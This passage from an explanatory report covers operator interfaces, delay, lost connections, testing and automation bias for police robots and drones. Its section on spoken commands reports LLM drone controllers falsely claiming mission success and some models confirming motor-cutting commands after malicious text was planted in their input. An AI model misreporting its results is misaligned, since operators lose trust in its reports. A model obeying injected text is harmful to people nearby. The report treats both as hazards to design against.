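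It is harder to say how much an interface should adapt. Senaratne and colleagues' work favours displays that adjust how much they show to what the operator needs. But software that hides information has to select what matters, and it may select wrongly just when something unusual happens. An operator who sees no battery reading cannot tell whether the battery is fine or the software is showing something else instead. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few essential items, such as battery, link and mode, in fixed positions and let only the rest change.

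Adjustable displays can also cause problems when officers share a control unit. Nielsen and colleagues recommend letting operators change their viewpoint, because people usually drive better from a view close to the robot's own and plan better from one further back. They also found that some people expect the camera to tilt up when they press "up", while others expect it to tilt down, so this setting should be adjustable too. But one officer may have to take over from another during an incident. If the previous operator preferred the opposite tilt setting, the camera will tilt down when the new one presses "up" to look at a window. The control unit could load each officer's settings at login, or show the current settings to the new operator before they send their first command.

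## Sending commands, delay and lost connections

Every command an officer gives a robot leaves some decisions to software. An officer using a joystick controls the robot's speed and direction continuously, while one who types "check the back door" leaves the software to choose the route, the height and even which door to check. Less specific commands are quicker to give, but they leave the software more decisions to get wrong.

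| Control | What the officer specifies | What the software fills in | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick or game controller | Speed and direction, continuously | Power to each motor, stability | Oversteering, using a stick in the wrong mode |
| Joint-by-joint arm control | Angle of each joint | Power to each motor | Gripper swings off target |
| Gripper-centred arm control | Position and direction of the gripper | Angles of all the joints | Elbow hits something, arm moves unexpectedly |
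| Preset pose | A stored position, such as "stowed" | Path of each joint to that position | Arm sweeps through an obstacle |
| Tap on a map or video | A destination | Route, speed and, on video, distance | Wrong spot, no route found |
| Speech or typing | A goal in ordinary words | Meaning of the words, order of the steps | Wrong object, wrong place, false report of success |

### Joysticks, robot arms and touchscreens

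A tracked robot with a jointed arm has more motors than a game controller has sticks, so the same stick often drives the tracks in one mode and moves the arm in another. An officer who forgets which mode is on may push forward to approach a bag and hit it with the arm. The handheld controls of the PackBot, a tracked robot that bomb squads use, also limit how much an officer can drive and move the arm at the same time, according to *An Embodied, Platform-invariant Architecture for Connecting High-level Spatial Commands to Platform Articulation* (2019). That makes it awkward to pull a door open, because the robot has to back away while its gripper holds the handle.

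Arms are harder to control than tracks because each joint moves everything beyond it. To push the gripper straight forward, an officer who controls the joints one at a time has to turn the shoulder a little, then the elbow, then the shoulder again. With gripper-centred control, the officer directs the gripper and software calculates the joint angles. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, often has more than one answer.

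An arm with two 50-centimetre sections can reach a target 71 centimetres straight ahead of the shoulder with its elbow raised or lowered. The software can tilt the first section up by 45 degrees and bend the second down by 90, which puts the elbow 35 centimetres above the line to the target. It can also tilt the first section down by 45 degrees and bend the second up by 90, which puts the elbow 35 centimetres below the line. If the arm is reaching through a car window, a low elbow will hit the door.

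*Implementing Virtual Reality for Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot* (2021) describes the same problem in a robot that copies the operator's hand. The system does not track the operator's elbow, so software positions the robot's elbow and occasionally produces irregular arm movements. The operator can therefore also grab and turn a single virtual joint. At the trials of a US disaster-robot competition, every team could control each joint individually. A police control unit needs this fallback too, and could show the arm's planned position on the screen before the arm moves.

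Preset poses save the officer from repeating long sequences of commands, such as those for folding the arm before the robot climbs stairs. But unless sensors cover the space around the arm, the software can account only for the arm's own shape. A movement that is safe in an empty corridor may then knock over a bottle on a nearby table.

A tap on a video picture gives the robot only a direction, unlike a tap on a map, which gives it a position. If the software assumes that the officer tapped the floor, it can calculate the distance by dividing the camera's height by the tangent of the angle below the horizon. With a camera 20 centimetres up, a point on the floor five metres away lies about 2.3 degrees below the horizon. Tapping one degree too low sends the robot to a point 3.5 metres away, and tapping one degree too high sends it to a point 8.9 metres away. On a 10-inch tablet showing a 60-degree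 view, one degree is about three and a half millimetres, less than the width of a gloved fingertip. The control unit should therefore mark the calculated destination on the map and let the officer drag it before the robot sets off.

Some control units combine several methods. Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues, in *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, tested one that let firefighters control a robot by driving it manually, giving spoken commands such as "move forward", or tapping a destination on the map or video. The robot changed its level of autonomy to suit the command, without a separate mode switch. In January 2011, three firefighters in Dortmund, Germany, used it to explore a mock tunnel accident for a total of 38 minutes. The route-planning software worked poorly in the clutter, so they had to drive manually. Driving and looking for a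 way through took eight to ten minutes of each run, which left two to five minutes to examine the scene. Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, and route planning has improved since then. But clutter, such as in a hoarder's flat, could still force a police operator to drive manually, so officers who normally tap destinations need to keep practising manual driving.

### Spoken and typed commands

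A large language model can turn a sentence such as "fly to the nearest hospital and come back" into a series of function calls like "take off" and "fly to this point". The drone's autopilot carries out each call and keeps the aircraft stable. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built such a system in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*. In simulation, they had eleven models fly eight missions five times each on two widely used autopilots. They scored the flights from telemetry, the data the aircraft sends back about its position and condition.

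On six routine missions, such as flying a 60-metre square, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of their trials on one autopilot and seven did so on the other. The models succeeded in 37 of 51 trials of a separate mission, which required them to find the nearest hospital through a map service, fly there and return. Six models flew small real drones inside netted cages and passed 25 of 27 scored trials. The simulation figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers replaced some failures with repeat flights but never replaced a pass.

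The models were much worse at timing. One routine mission included a hover of about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 hovers came within two seconds of that. The shortest lasted 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7. A language model has no clock, and in this system it could wait only by making another function call, which typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. When Ramos Silva and Burke included hover length in the scoring, the number of models that reached 90 per cent on the first autopilot fell from eight to one. If officers need a drone to light a yard for exactly as long as they take to cross it, an ordinary timer or a person should control the light.

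More seriously for an operator, the models often reported success when they had failed. Of 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and in half of these the model reported in its closing message that the mission was complete. In 23 cases the drone software had returned an accurate but easily misread message, most often the word "success", sent when the drone had accepted a movement command but had not yet moved. In 34 cases nothing from the software supported the claim. One model reported the mission complete while giving the drone's position as 1,209 metres from its launch point. An interface should therefore display "arrived" only when position data confirm it, even if the language model has reported arrival.

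These results are far better than those in *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), where the best pairing of small open models completed 40 per cent of its missions. Harder instructions still cause trouble. In one test in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a model had to read the numbers on three signs and add them up before sending a drone into a corridor. Only two of the nine models that flew the same episode collected all three numbers first. Switching off step-by-step reasoning cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 80 per cent to 40, while giving three models a map raised their success rate from 23 per cent to 57. Each figure rests on only 10 or 30 attempts, but they suggest that an instruction like "look in all three garages, then follow the man in the red jacket" is much riskier than "fly to the car park".

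Ambiguous instructions are another source of error. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, tested a drone system that sends the operator a yes-or-no question when an instruction could mean two things. The software first plans a route for each interpretation, and skips the question if the routes are almost the same. In 20 trials, a real drone was told to take medicine from "the box" to an injured person when there were several boxes. The system succeeded every time, compared with 35 per cent for a version without questions. In a simulated warehouse fire, it used 1.4 questions on average, compared with 2.0 for a version that sent a question about every uncertainty.

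The method works only if the operator knows the answer. "Do you mean the red box?" is easy to answer, but the system also asked whether smoke was safe to fly through, and an operator who sees only the drone's video may not know. The control unit should offer "don't know" as an answer and treat it as a reason to wait or take the longer route. Planning with questions also took about 21 seconds, which is acceptable for delivering medicine but too slow for following a suspect.

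A simpler safeguard is to show the officer the interpreted command before the robot carries it out. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) describes a system that turns a typed request into program code and sends it to a simulated drone once the user confirms. Few officers could spot a mistake in program code. A read-back in plain words, such as "Fly to the north gate at 60 metres", is easier to check, but if the language model writes it, the read-back could name the north gate while the command contains the south gate's coordinates. It's safer for the control unit to plot the command's coordinates on the map and show the route, height and time of arrival beside the read-back.

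Ramos Silva and Burke's software asked for confirmation before dangerous commands such as cutting the motors, but it sent the request to the language model rather than the operator. When the researchers planted malicious text in the models' input, some models confirmed the dangerous command. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button that the operator presses. A boundary that the model couldn't override worked better. In 62 trials a model ordered the drone out of its permitted area, and the software blocked the command every time.

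If officers had to confirm every command, simple commands would take longer and officers would soon confirm out of habit. Confirmation suits commands that are hard to undo, such as entering a building or leaving a planned search area. A "stop" command should never need confirmation or pass through a language model, which adds seconds when delay matters most, so the officer needs a physical stop button.

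### Where the delay comes from

The time between an event and the robot's response has several parts. The following invented values are for a drone flying at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) towards a cable.

| Stage | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture | 0.03 s | 0.3 m |
| Drone compresses the video | 0.08 s | 0.8 m |
| Network carries the video to the operator | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
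| Control unit decodes and displays it | 0.09 s | 0.9 m |
| Operator notices the cable and moves the stick | 0.70 s | 7.0 m |
| Network carries the command back | 0.10 s | 1.0 m |
| Drone's software and motors respond | 0.05 s | 0.5 m |
| Total | 1.20 s | 12.0 m |

The link adds a delay of 0.5 seconds and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, so at 10 metres per second the drone travels 10 × (0.5 + 0.7) = 12 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10 metres (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), so the drone needs 22 metres to stop. If the cable first becomes visible at 20 metres, the drone hits it. Cutting the network's video delay from 0.15 to 0.05 seconds would save only one metre, whereas halving the speed would reduce the stopping distance to 8.5 metres.

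The video delay of real drones is similar to this example while the signal is good. Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report*, measured it for seven small drones in tests for the US Army. They put one stopwatch in front of the drone's camera and a synchronised one beside the operator's screen, then filmed the screen and the second stopwatch together to get the difference between the two times. The delay was mostly between 180 and 400 milliseconds, even through several interior walls, but it could rise abruptly near the edge of coverage. One drone's delay rose from 180 milliseconds behind four plasterboard walls to almost eight seconds when a concrete wall was added, and two others' delays exceeded two seconds through concrete floors. The models tested are several years old, but thick walls still weaken radio signals, and police fly drones into concrete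 buildings.

An operator may not notice such a change if nothing in the picture is moving. A man could leave a room and the screen would still show him there for another eight seconds. The control unit therefore needs to measure and display the delay continuously instead of relying on the manufacturer's advertised figure.

### What delay does to control, and how to reduce its effects

With a short delay, an operator steers by making small corrections and watching the result. As the delay grows, the operator pushes further before seeing the result, and the robot goes too far. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on a large amount of robot-arm teleoperation, describes operators who overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct in the opposite direction. The effect is strongest in fine tasks, such as reaching a two-centimetre target. Reducing the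 delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further benefit.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while the software delayed their commands by between zero and 500 milliseconds. The researchers compared each delay with the next and first found a significant drop in speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were working harder before their driving got worse. The researchers propose a limit of 400 milliseconds because brain activity levelled off there. This seems too high for police, since driving had already deteriorated by 300 milliseconds, and the participants, whose average age was 23, did not also have to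 listen to a radio or watch a suspect.

How much delay matters depends on the task. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid robot that copies its operator's movements, with ten trials of each task. Adding delay cut the share of table-tennis balls the robot returned from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, but only slowed cube stacking, from 7.6 seconds to 10.1. Most bomb-disposal work resembles stacking cubes because the object, such as a suitcase, stays still, while following a running man with a drone is closer to table tennis because the target moves.

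When the delay is long, operators tend to move a little, stop, wait for the picture and move again. The American engineer William Ferrell showed in the 1960s that operators can complete a task with this move-and-wait strategy, but the time needed grows in proportion to the delay. An operator who makes 20 small movements waits 10 seconds in total with a half-second delay and 160 seconds with an eight-second delay. Move-and-wait suits a tracked robot on level ground. It works for a drone only if the aircraft can hold its position between commands, and a gust during the wait may spoil the last correction.

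A predictive display shows the operator where the robot should be by now. The software calculates this from the commands already sent and the robot's normal response to them, then draws a moving outline ahead of the robot's position in the delayed video. *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations* (2024) describes an early version, the "phantom robot", a virtual copy that the operator moved over the video of the real one. It gave promising results in a simple tapping task. But the software can predict only what it has a model of. It can draw the robot rolling through a doorway but can't account for someone having just closed the door, and if the tracks slip on a wet floor, the outline will move farther than the robot does. The outline should look clearly different from the video and disappear when the prediction no longer matches it.

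Onboard obstacle avoidance deals with delay more directly, because the robot can stop for a wall without waiting for the operator. In the cable example, it would avoid both the 0.5-second link delay and the 0.7-second human reaction time, if the sensors could detect something that thin. The drawback is that it can also keep the robot from going where the operator wants. Drury and colleagues saw rescue robots stop short of openings that the operator wanted them to pass through.

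*TEAR* (2026) tested a remotely controlled robot arm in simulation. Longer delays mainly made successful attempts slower, while severe loss of data packets also made the arm fail more often. When packets were lost, the arm could be left acting on an old or incomplete command. To prevent this in a ground robot, each driving command can carry an expiry time. If the last command was "forward" and no new one arrives within, for example, half a second, the robot stops.

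### When the connection breaks

A robot that loses the link to its operator has to follow a response chosen in advance. Common choices are to stop or hover, retrace its route, return to its starting point, or land. Any of these can be right or dangerous, depending on the scene.

When a ground robot loses its connection, stopping is usually safest, but on a staircase it may slide or block the officers behind it. Retracing its route may bring it back into radio range, unless someone has shut the door it came through. Hovering gives a drone's link time to recover, but it uses up battery and may keep the drone within reach of a suspect. Landing ends the flight quickly, which is sensible over an empty yard but not over a crowd or a motorway. Returning to base works well outdoors, but inside a building the drone may hit a ceiling if it takes the direct route.

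To return, a drone must also know where it is. Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel (2025), in *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook*, report tests from May 2023 in which operators sent small drones up to 1,200 metres away and commanded them to return automatically. Using satellite positioning, three models landed within two metres of the starting point. On another flight, one of these models returned by camera alone and missed by 41 metres, which in a city could put it on the wrong roof or in the road. Three other models had no automatic return. The operators gave the command over a working link, so the tests measured how well the drones navigated but not whether they would have recognised a lost link.

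A partly broken link can be worse than a complete loss of connection. In the 2022 tests, Norton and colleagues transmitted radio interference while drones hovered indoors. One drone, receiving very few of the pilot's inputs, got stuck climbing, veered left and then right, and crashed into a wall. A complete break would have been a clear trigger for the drone's lost-link response.

Another option is to continue the mission. Ramos Silva and Burke's system completed a simulated 37.8-minute survey even though the program that had started it was disconnected for four minutes. Continuing is suitable for a survey of an empty flood plain. Over a demonstration, the drone would fly above people for those four minutes with nobody watching its camera, so the police would need a strong reason to let it continue.

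The right response to a lost connection can change several times in one flight. A drone outdoors might return to its dock, but when it enters a warehouse the operator may want it to land. The control unit should always show the current setting, such as "If link lost: land", and prompt the operator to review it when the drone crosses a doorway or a marked boundary. The setting has to be stored on the drone before the connection breaks, because nobody can change it afterwards.

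Signal bars give some warning, but their meaning differs between control units. In the 2023 range tests, one drone still showed two bars out of five at 700 metres and had lost its connection at 800. Another flew at 500 and 600 metres with a single bar. Operators would benefit more from seeing how the delay and the share of missing data are changing, and from an alert at a level the force has chosen from its own tests.

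When the connection is lost, the screen usually keeps showing the last picture it received, and a frozen picture of an empty corridor looks like live video of one. The control unit should dim or outline the frozen picture and show its age in large figures. On the map, it can mark the robot's last known position and draw a circle around it that grows as fast as the robot could be moving. For a drone that could be moving at 5 metres per second, the circle has a radius of 50 metres after ten seconds. Beside the circle, a message such as "No contact for 10 s. Expected: return to roof at 60 m" gives the operator something to tell officers on the ground, and the word "expected" shows that this is unconfirmed.

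Operators also need to know which commands will still work when the picture is old but some data are getting through. When telemetry was out of date, Ramos Silva and Burke's system blocked commands that would start a movement but still allowed emergency landing and return. A police control unit could grey out the blocked buttons and show the reason.

### Timed tests for robots and their operators

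The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has led the development of more than 50 tests for robots used in emergencies. Many have become standards published by ASTM International. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* explains that each test has an apparatus that anyone can copy, a set procedure, a measure of performance and a definition of a fault. Faults include software problems at the operator control unit as well as a stuck or broken robot.

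Jacoff, Virts and Saidi describe the tests that bomb technicians use for training. The operator works out of sight of the robot, and preferably out of earshot, so all information has to come through the interface. In one test, the operator drives the robot forwards and backwards along two parallel rails without falling off. In another, the operator points the camera at pairs of targets, one near and one far, and reads the details. Other tests involve carrying weights over crossing ramps, opening doors and placing tools around a mock bomb. In 2015, more than 200 bomb technicians trained on 30 such tests at four events, with over 100 robots.

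In tests that evaluate a robot, its maker provides an expert operator, who repeats each task 10 to 30 times. The robot passes with no faults in 10 repetitions, one fault in 20 or three faults in 30. The committee chose these thresholds to give roughly 80 per cent confidence that the robot is at least 80 per cent reliable. A robot that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of completing ten repetitions in a row, so doing so is fairly good evidence that a robot is more reliable than that. However, 80 per cent reliability still allows one failure in five, which is a lot when handling a bomb, and organisations that sponsor tests can set a stricter threshold.

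Tests used for training usually last 10 minutes each, and operators compare their rate of completed tasks with an expert's. An officer who completes six tasks when the expert completes 15 scores 40 per cent. Jacoff and colleagues suggest calling operators novices below 40 per cent, proficient from 40 to 79 and experts from 80. In *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, Jacoff (2022) gives the formula "Mission Success = Robotic System Capabilities + Remote Operator Proficiency".

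A low score alone doesn't show whether the officer or the control unit is to blame. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026) explains that the control unit's design may affect the operator's performance in the newest standard test, in which the robot rotates objects. If one officer in a squad scores 40 per cent and the others 80, the officer probably needs practice. If the whole squad is still at 40 per cent after weeks of training, the interface is probably poor and the maker's expert has learned to work around it. A force buying a robot should therefore ask for the expert's results and then have its own officers take the same tests.

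NIST and ASTM describe operators' skills as perishable, so a two-year-old certificate is weak evidence of how well an officer drives a robot today. A squad could repeat a few ten-minute tests every month to see whose scores are falling.

The tests leave out some of what makes police work difficult. NIST's procedures are not meant to surprise operators, who may practise them in advance, so a high score does not show that an officer would notice an unexpected person behind a door. ASTM's Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots lists finished standards for radio range but only a draft test for video latency. But ASTM recommends also including its dexterity test in realistic exercises, to measure how much poor light, weather or radio links reduce performance. A police force could measure the effect of delay by having its technicians take the dexterity test once over a normal link and once with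 half a second of delay added.

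## Dividing the work between officer and automation

Software now does much of the flying on drone calls, so an officer who does well in every timed driving test may seldom need those skills there. People are not naturally good at supervising automation, and the control unit can make supervision easier or harder.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, defined ten levels of automation. The levels range from a person doing everything to the machine acting without human input. The following table applies them to launching a police drone.

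| Level | What happens when a call comes in |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer chooses a drone and launches it without help |
| 2 | The software lists every available drone |
| 3 | The software lists the two or three most suitable drones |
| 4 | The software recommends one drone |
| 5 | The software launches the recommended drone if the officer approves |
| 6 | The software launches it after a countdown unless the officer cancels |
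| 7 | The software launches it and then informs the officer |
| 8 | The software launches it and informs the officer only on request |
| 9 | The software launches it and informs the officer only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | The software launches it and takes no notice of the officer |

The biggest change for police comes between levels 5 and 6. If the officer is busy on the radio, the drone stays on the roof at level 5 but takes off at level 6.

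In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single number cannot describe a whole system. A gunshot detector, for example, may gather and analyse sound almost automatically while a person still decides whether to send a drone.

The next table applies both ideas to a drone call that begins with a gunshot alert. It combines functions that US police forces and their suppliers describe, and the levels are approximate.

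| Step | Main kind of work | What the software does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Gathering, analysing | Picks up a bang and locates it | A reviewer listens and confirms that it was gunfire | 5 |
| Launch decision | Deciding | Marks the place on the pilot's map | The pilot judges whether to send a drone and clicks | 5 |
| Route | Deciding, acting | Plans the route and flies it | The pilot watches for problems | 7 |
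| Search | Gathering | Holds the drone steady | The pilot steers and points the camera | 1 |
| Identifying a person | Analysing | May highlight people in the picture | The pilot compares them with the description | 1 to 4 |
| Following | Acting | Keeps the chosen person in view | The pilot chooses the person and checks the software is still following them | 7 |
| Return | Deciding, acting | Flies back when the battery is low or the link fails, and lands | The pilot can order an earlier return | 7 |

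The flight to the scene is easy to automate because the software has the coordinates. Manual work begins on arrival, when nobody yet knows where to look. The pilot, who has spent the last minute reading notes about the call, must immediately make sense of an unfamiliar street.

The levels describe how a system is designed, which may differ from how people use it. If a pilot approves every launch without reading the alert, a level 5 system works much like a level 7 system.

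### Automatic launch and tracking in 2026

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a technology testing centre linked to the US Department of Justice, distinguishes three ways to launch a drone from a fixed site. A pilot can launch it from beside the drone or from a remote centre, or a sensor such as a gunshot detector can trigger an automatic launch. Companies already market the third kind. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Drone System Integrates Wireless Gunshot Detection for Rapid Response* (2025) describes a product that automatically launches a drone less than ten seconds after a shot and then uses onboard software to find people. The article names no police force that uses it.

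Most police forces that have described their procedures involve a person in the decision to launch a drone. *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, published by SoundThinking, the company that makes the gunshot detector used in Omaha, Nebraska, describes that city's procedure. A human reviewer confirms the gunfire within about 60 seconds of the shot. The alert then appears on the police drone dashboard, and a pilot can launch a drone in about 20 seconds. The drone climbs to 200 feet and flies to the location by itself. The reviewer therefore decides whether the noise was a gunshot, and the pilot decides whether to send a drone.

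Number-plate alerts work in much the same way. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers and drones, says that when a camera spots a car on a police watch list, the software prepares the drone and the pilot sends it with a mouse click. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that San Francisco's police also connect plate readers with drone pilots at a central site.

Manufacturers' descriptions can be contradictory about whether a person must approve a launch. The US drone maker Skydio says on one page that alerts "automatically initiate" launches. In a later statement, from about September 2026, it describes the same kinds of alert as markers on a map, which an authorised pilot evaluates before launching. Flock Safety advertises launch systems that work without human intervention, but in its plate-reader example a pilot clicks to launch the drone. Before buying such a system, a police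 force should ask what the drone does if nobody clicks.

The clearest exception is Miami Beach, Florida. CJTTEC reports that police there are testing a feature for officers who need backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its location, and a drone launches and flies there without a pilot's input. The officer still asks for help but can't check the weather or the airspace from the roadside, so the software or someone in the control room has to. Most of the department's flights remain manual. EFF therefore correctly describes a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous drones, but ordinary practice had not gone that far in 2026.

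Even where a pilot approves each launch, the decision can be very quick. Skydio says drones in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, are airborne within 10 seconds of an emergency call, when the caller may have said little more than an address. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the call and runs through a mental checklist before asking a pilot on a roof to launch. According to CJTTEC, the drone often arrives within 70 seconds of launch, so a few seconds' thought should add little to the response time. A force can find out whether approval makes a difference by recording how often pilots decline a launch, and why.

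Software can also follow people and vehicles. In Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, compares his company's tracking software to a novice or intermediate pilot. The software can lose a car that turns behind a building, and Skydio is training it to anticipate such moves. Flock Safety sells a similar function that follows a car while the operator confirms its number plate.

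It is harder for a pilot to notice that a tracker has switched to somebody else than that it has lost its target, because the video stays steady after a switch. If two people in dark jackets pass each other under a tree, for example, the software may start following the wrong one. The control unit could show a still picture of the original target beside the live video and prompt the pilot to compare them whenever the target has been out of sight.

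### Fading attention and losing the picture

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. An officer who watches a patrol drone's video of an empty shoreline all night may find it almost as monotonous as the dial.

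Reliable automation can make the problem worse. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and catch engine faults that the monitoring software missed. When the software's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, people caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engine caught nearly all of them. A police pilot who talks to officers by radio while the drone flies itself is more like the people with several tasks.

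An operator can pay attention and still understand less when a machine does the work. Endsley and Kiris showed this in 1995. They gave people a car-navigation task with different levels of automation, then made the automation fail. People who had used full automation noticed as much as the others but understood less, and they were slower to make decisions on their own. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". A police pilot who steers a drone down a street will probably remember which houses back on to the alley, but a pilot whose drone flies itself may see the same video without working that out.

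The evidence from ground robots is less direct but similar. *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* (Gabrecht, 2016) reports experiments in which people and a partly autonomous rescue robot searched for targets together. In more complex tasks, people left more of the searching to the robot and missed more of its errors. The robot significantly improved the team's results and saved time, compared with manual driving, only when it was 97 per cent reliable on average. Supervising less reliable robots may have taken as much effort as the automation saved. The 97 per cent figure applies to one task and shouldn't serve as a minimum standard for police robots, but it is a reason to test any new automatic mode against manual control.

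*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a useful method for testing whether an operator's intervention helps. People with varying expertise watched a simulated robot explore a tunnel and gave it a new destination when they thought it needed help. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with that of a planned failure, then continued the simulation from the chosen destination. A police force could use this method to distinguish officers who notice a problem late from those who notice it promptly but send the robot somewhere unhelpful.

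### Sudden handovers and confused modes

Most research on handovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between this signal and the driver's first conscious input. In many experiments it is two or three seconds, but a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

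People need several seconds to understand a traffic scene. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 120 metres in 12 seconds.

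Unlike a car on a motorway, a drone can usually hover while its pilot works out what is happening. When its software can no longer cope, the drone should slow down or stop before handing control to the pilot, if there is room. This is harder during a chase, because hovering for 12 seconds may mean losing the suspect. In that case, a second officer who has been watching throughout could direct the pilot.

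Early warning also helps if the software can predict the handover. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes a driving experiment in which people busy with another task got 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice from a sound and a message, with a countdown on the screen. They could take control at any point by pressing a button. A similar countdown would suit a drone approaching the edge of its permitted area. A countdown can't help when a camera fails without warning, so training has to include handovers without notice.

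Mode confusion happens when the operator thinks the machine is in one mode and it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute because the autopilot was in the wrong mode. The two settings looked very similar on the display. The rescue workers who didn't realise that their robot was in safe mode made the same kind of mistake.

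On a police drone, the stick might steer the aircraft in manual mode but only change the viewing angle in following mode. A pilot who thinks the drone is in manual mode could push the stick to avoid a crane and only change the view of the suspect. Player and Stoltz say in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that Skydio's software gives the pilot manual control with one click. When taking over, the pilot also needs to know how fast the drone is moving and what the sticks will now do. The screen could show "Following: sticks move the view" and switch to "Manual: sticks fly the drone" when the pilot takes over, with a distinct sound for each change.

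### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of omission by declaring a garden empty because the software highlighted nobody, and an error of commission by stopping a car because the software misread its plate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, recommends a strict measure of commission errors, taken from an earlier review. The experimenter counts how often people change a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. This separates the effect of the advice from mistakes people would have made anyway.

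*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a similar design to study future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that their reliance on the algorithm was closer to what was warranted.

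That is encouraging for police training, but the study can't establish that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one country, and they took the survey later, when people had more experience of AI. The study also lasted only about 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about an officer at the end of a night shift.

The strength of automation bias seems to depend on a study's participants and their task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and benefited from finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. Trained officers may therefore be less susceptible than the most striking experiments suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed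 evidence on whether time pressure increases the bias.

The interface can also encourage people to leave errors uncorrected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. On a police control unit, rejecting a match should therefore take no more taps than accepting it, because busy officers will be tempted to confirm if that takes one tap and rejecting opens a form that asks for reasons.

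Teaching officers to distrust the software isn't a solution. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Reliable software can also make people complacent. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The practical answer is to include some wrong alerts in training, so that officers learn what the software typically confuses.

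### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

When the target is rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if the detector is seldom wrong. Suppose a drone searching a wood for a missing man takes 10,000 pictures, and he is visible in ten of them. The software flags 95 per cent of pictures that contain a person and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that don't.

It will flag 9.5 of the ten pictures with the man, on average, and about 100 of the other 9,990. In total it judges about 99 per cent of the pictures correctly, yet only 9.5 of its 109 or so alerts are right, or 9 per cent. The general formula is:

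share of alerts that are right = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of pictures that contain a person (0.001), h is the share of those that the software flags (0.95), and f is the share of empty pictures that it wrongly flags (0.01).

The police force can raise the threshold so that the software needs stronger evidence before it alerts the operator. The following invented values illustrate a general trade-off.

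| Setting | Pictures of the man flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (h = 95%, f = 1%) | 9.5 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
| High threshold (h = 80%, f = 0.1%) | 8 of 10 | 10 | 44% |

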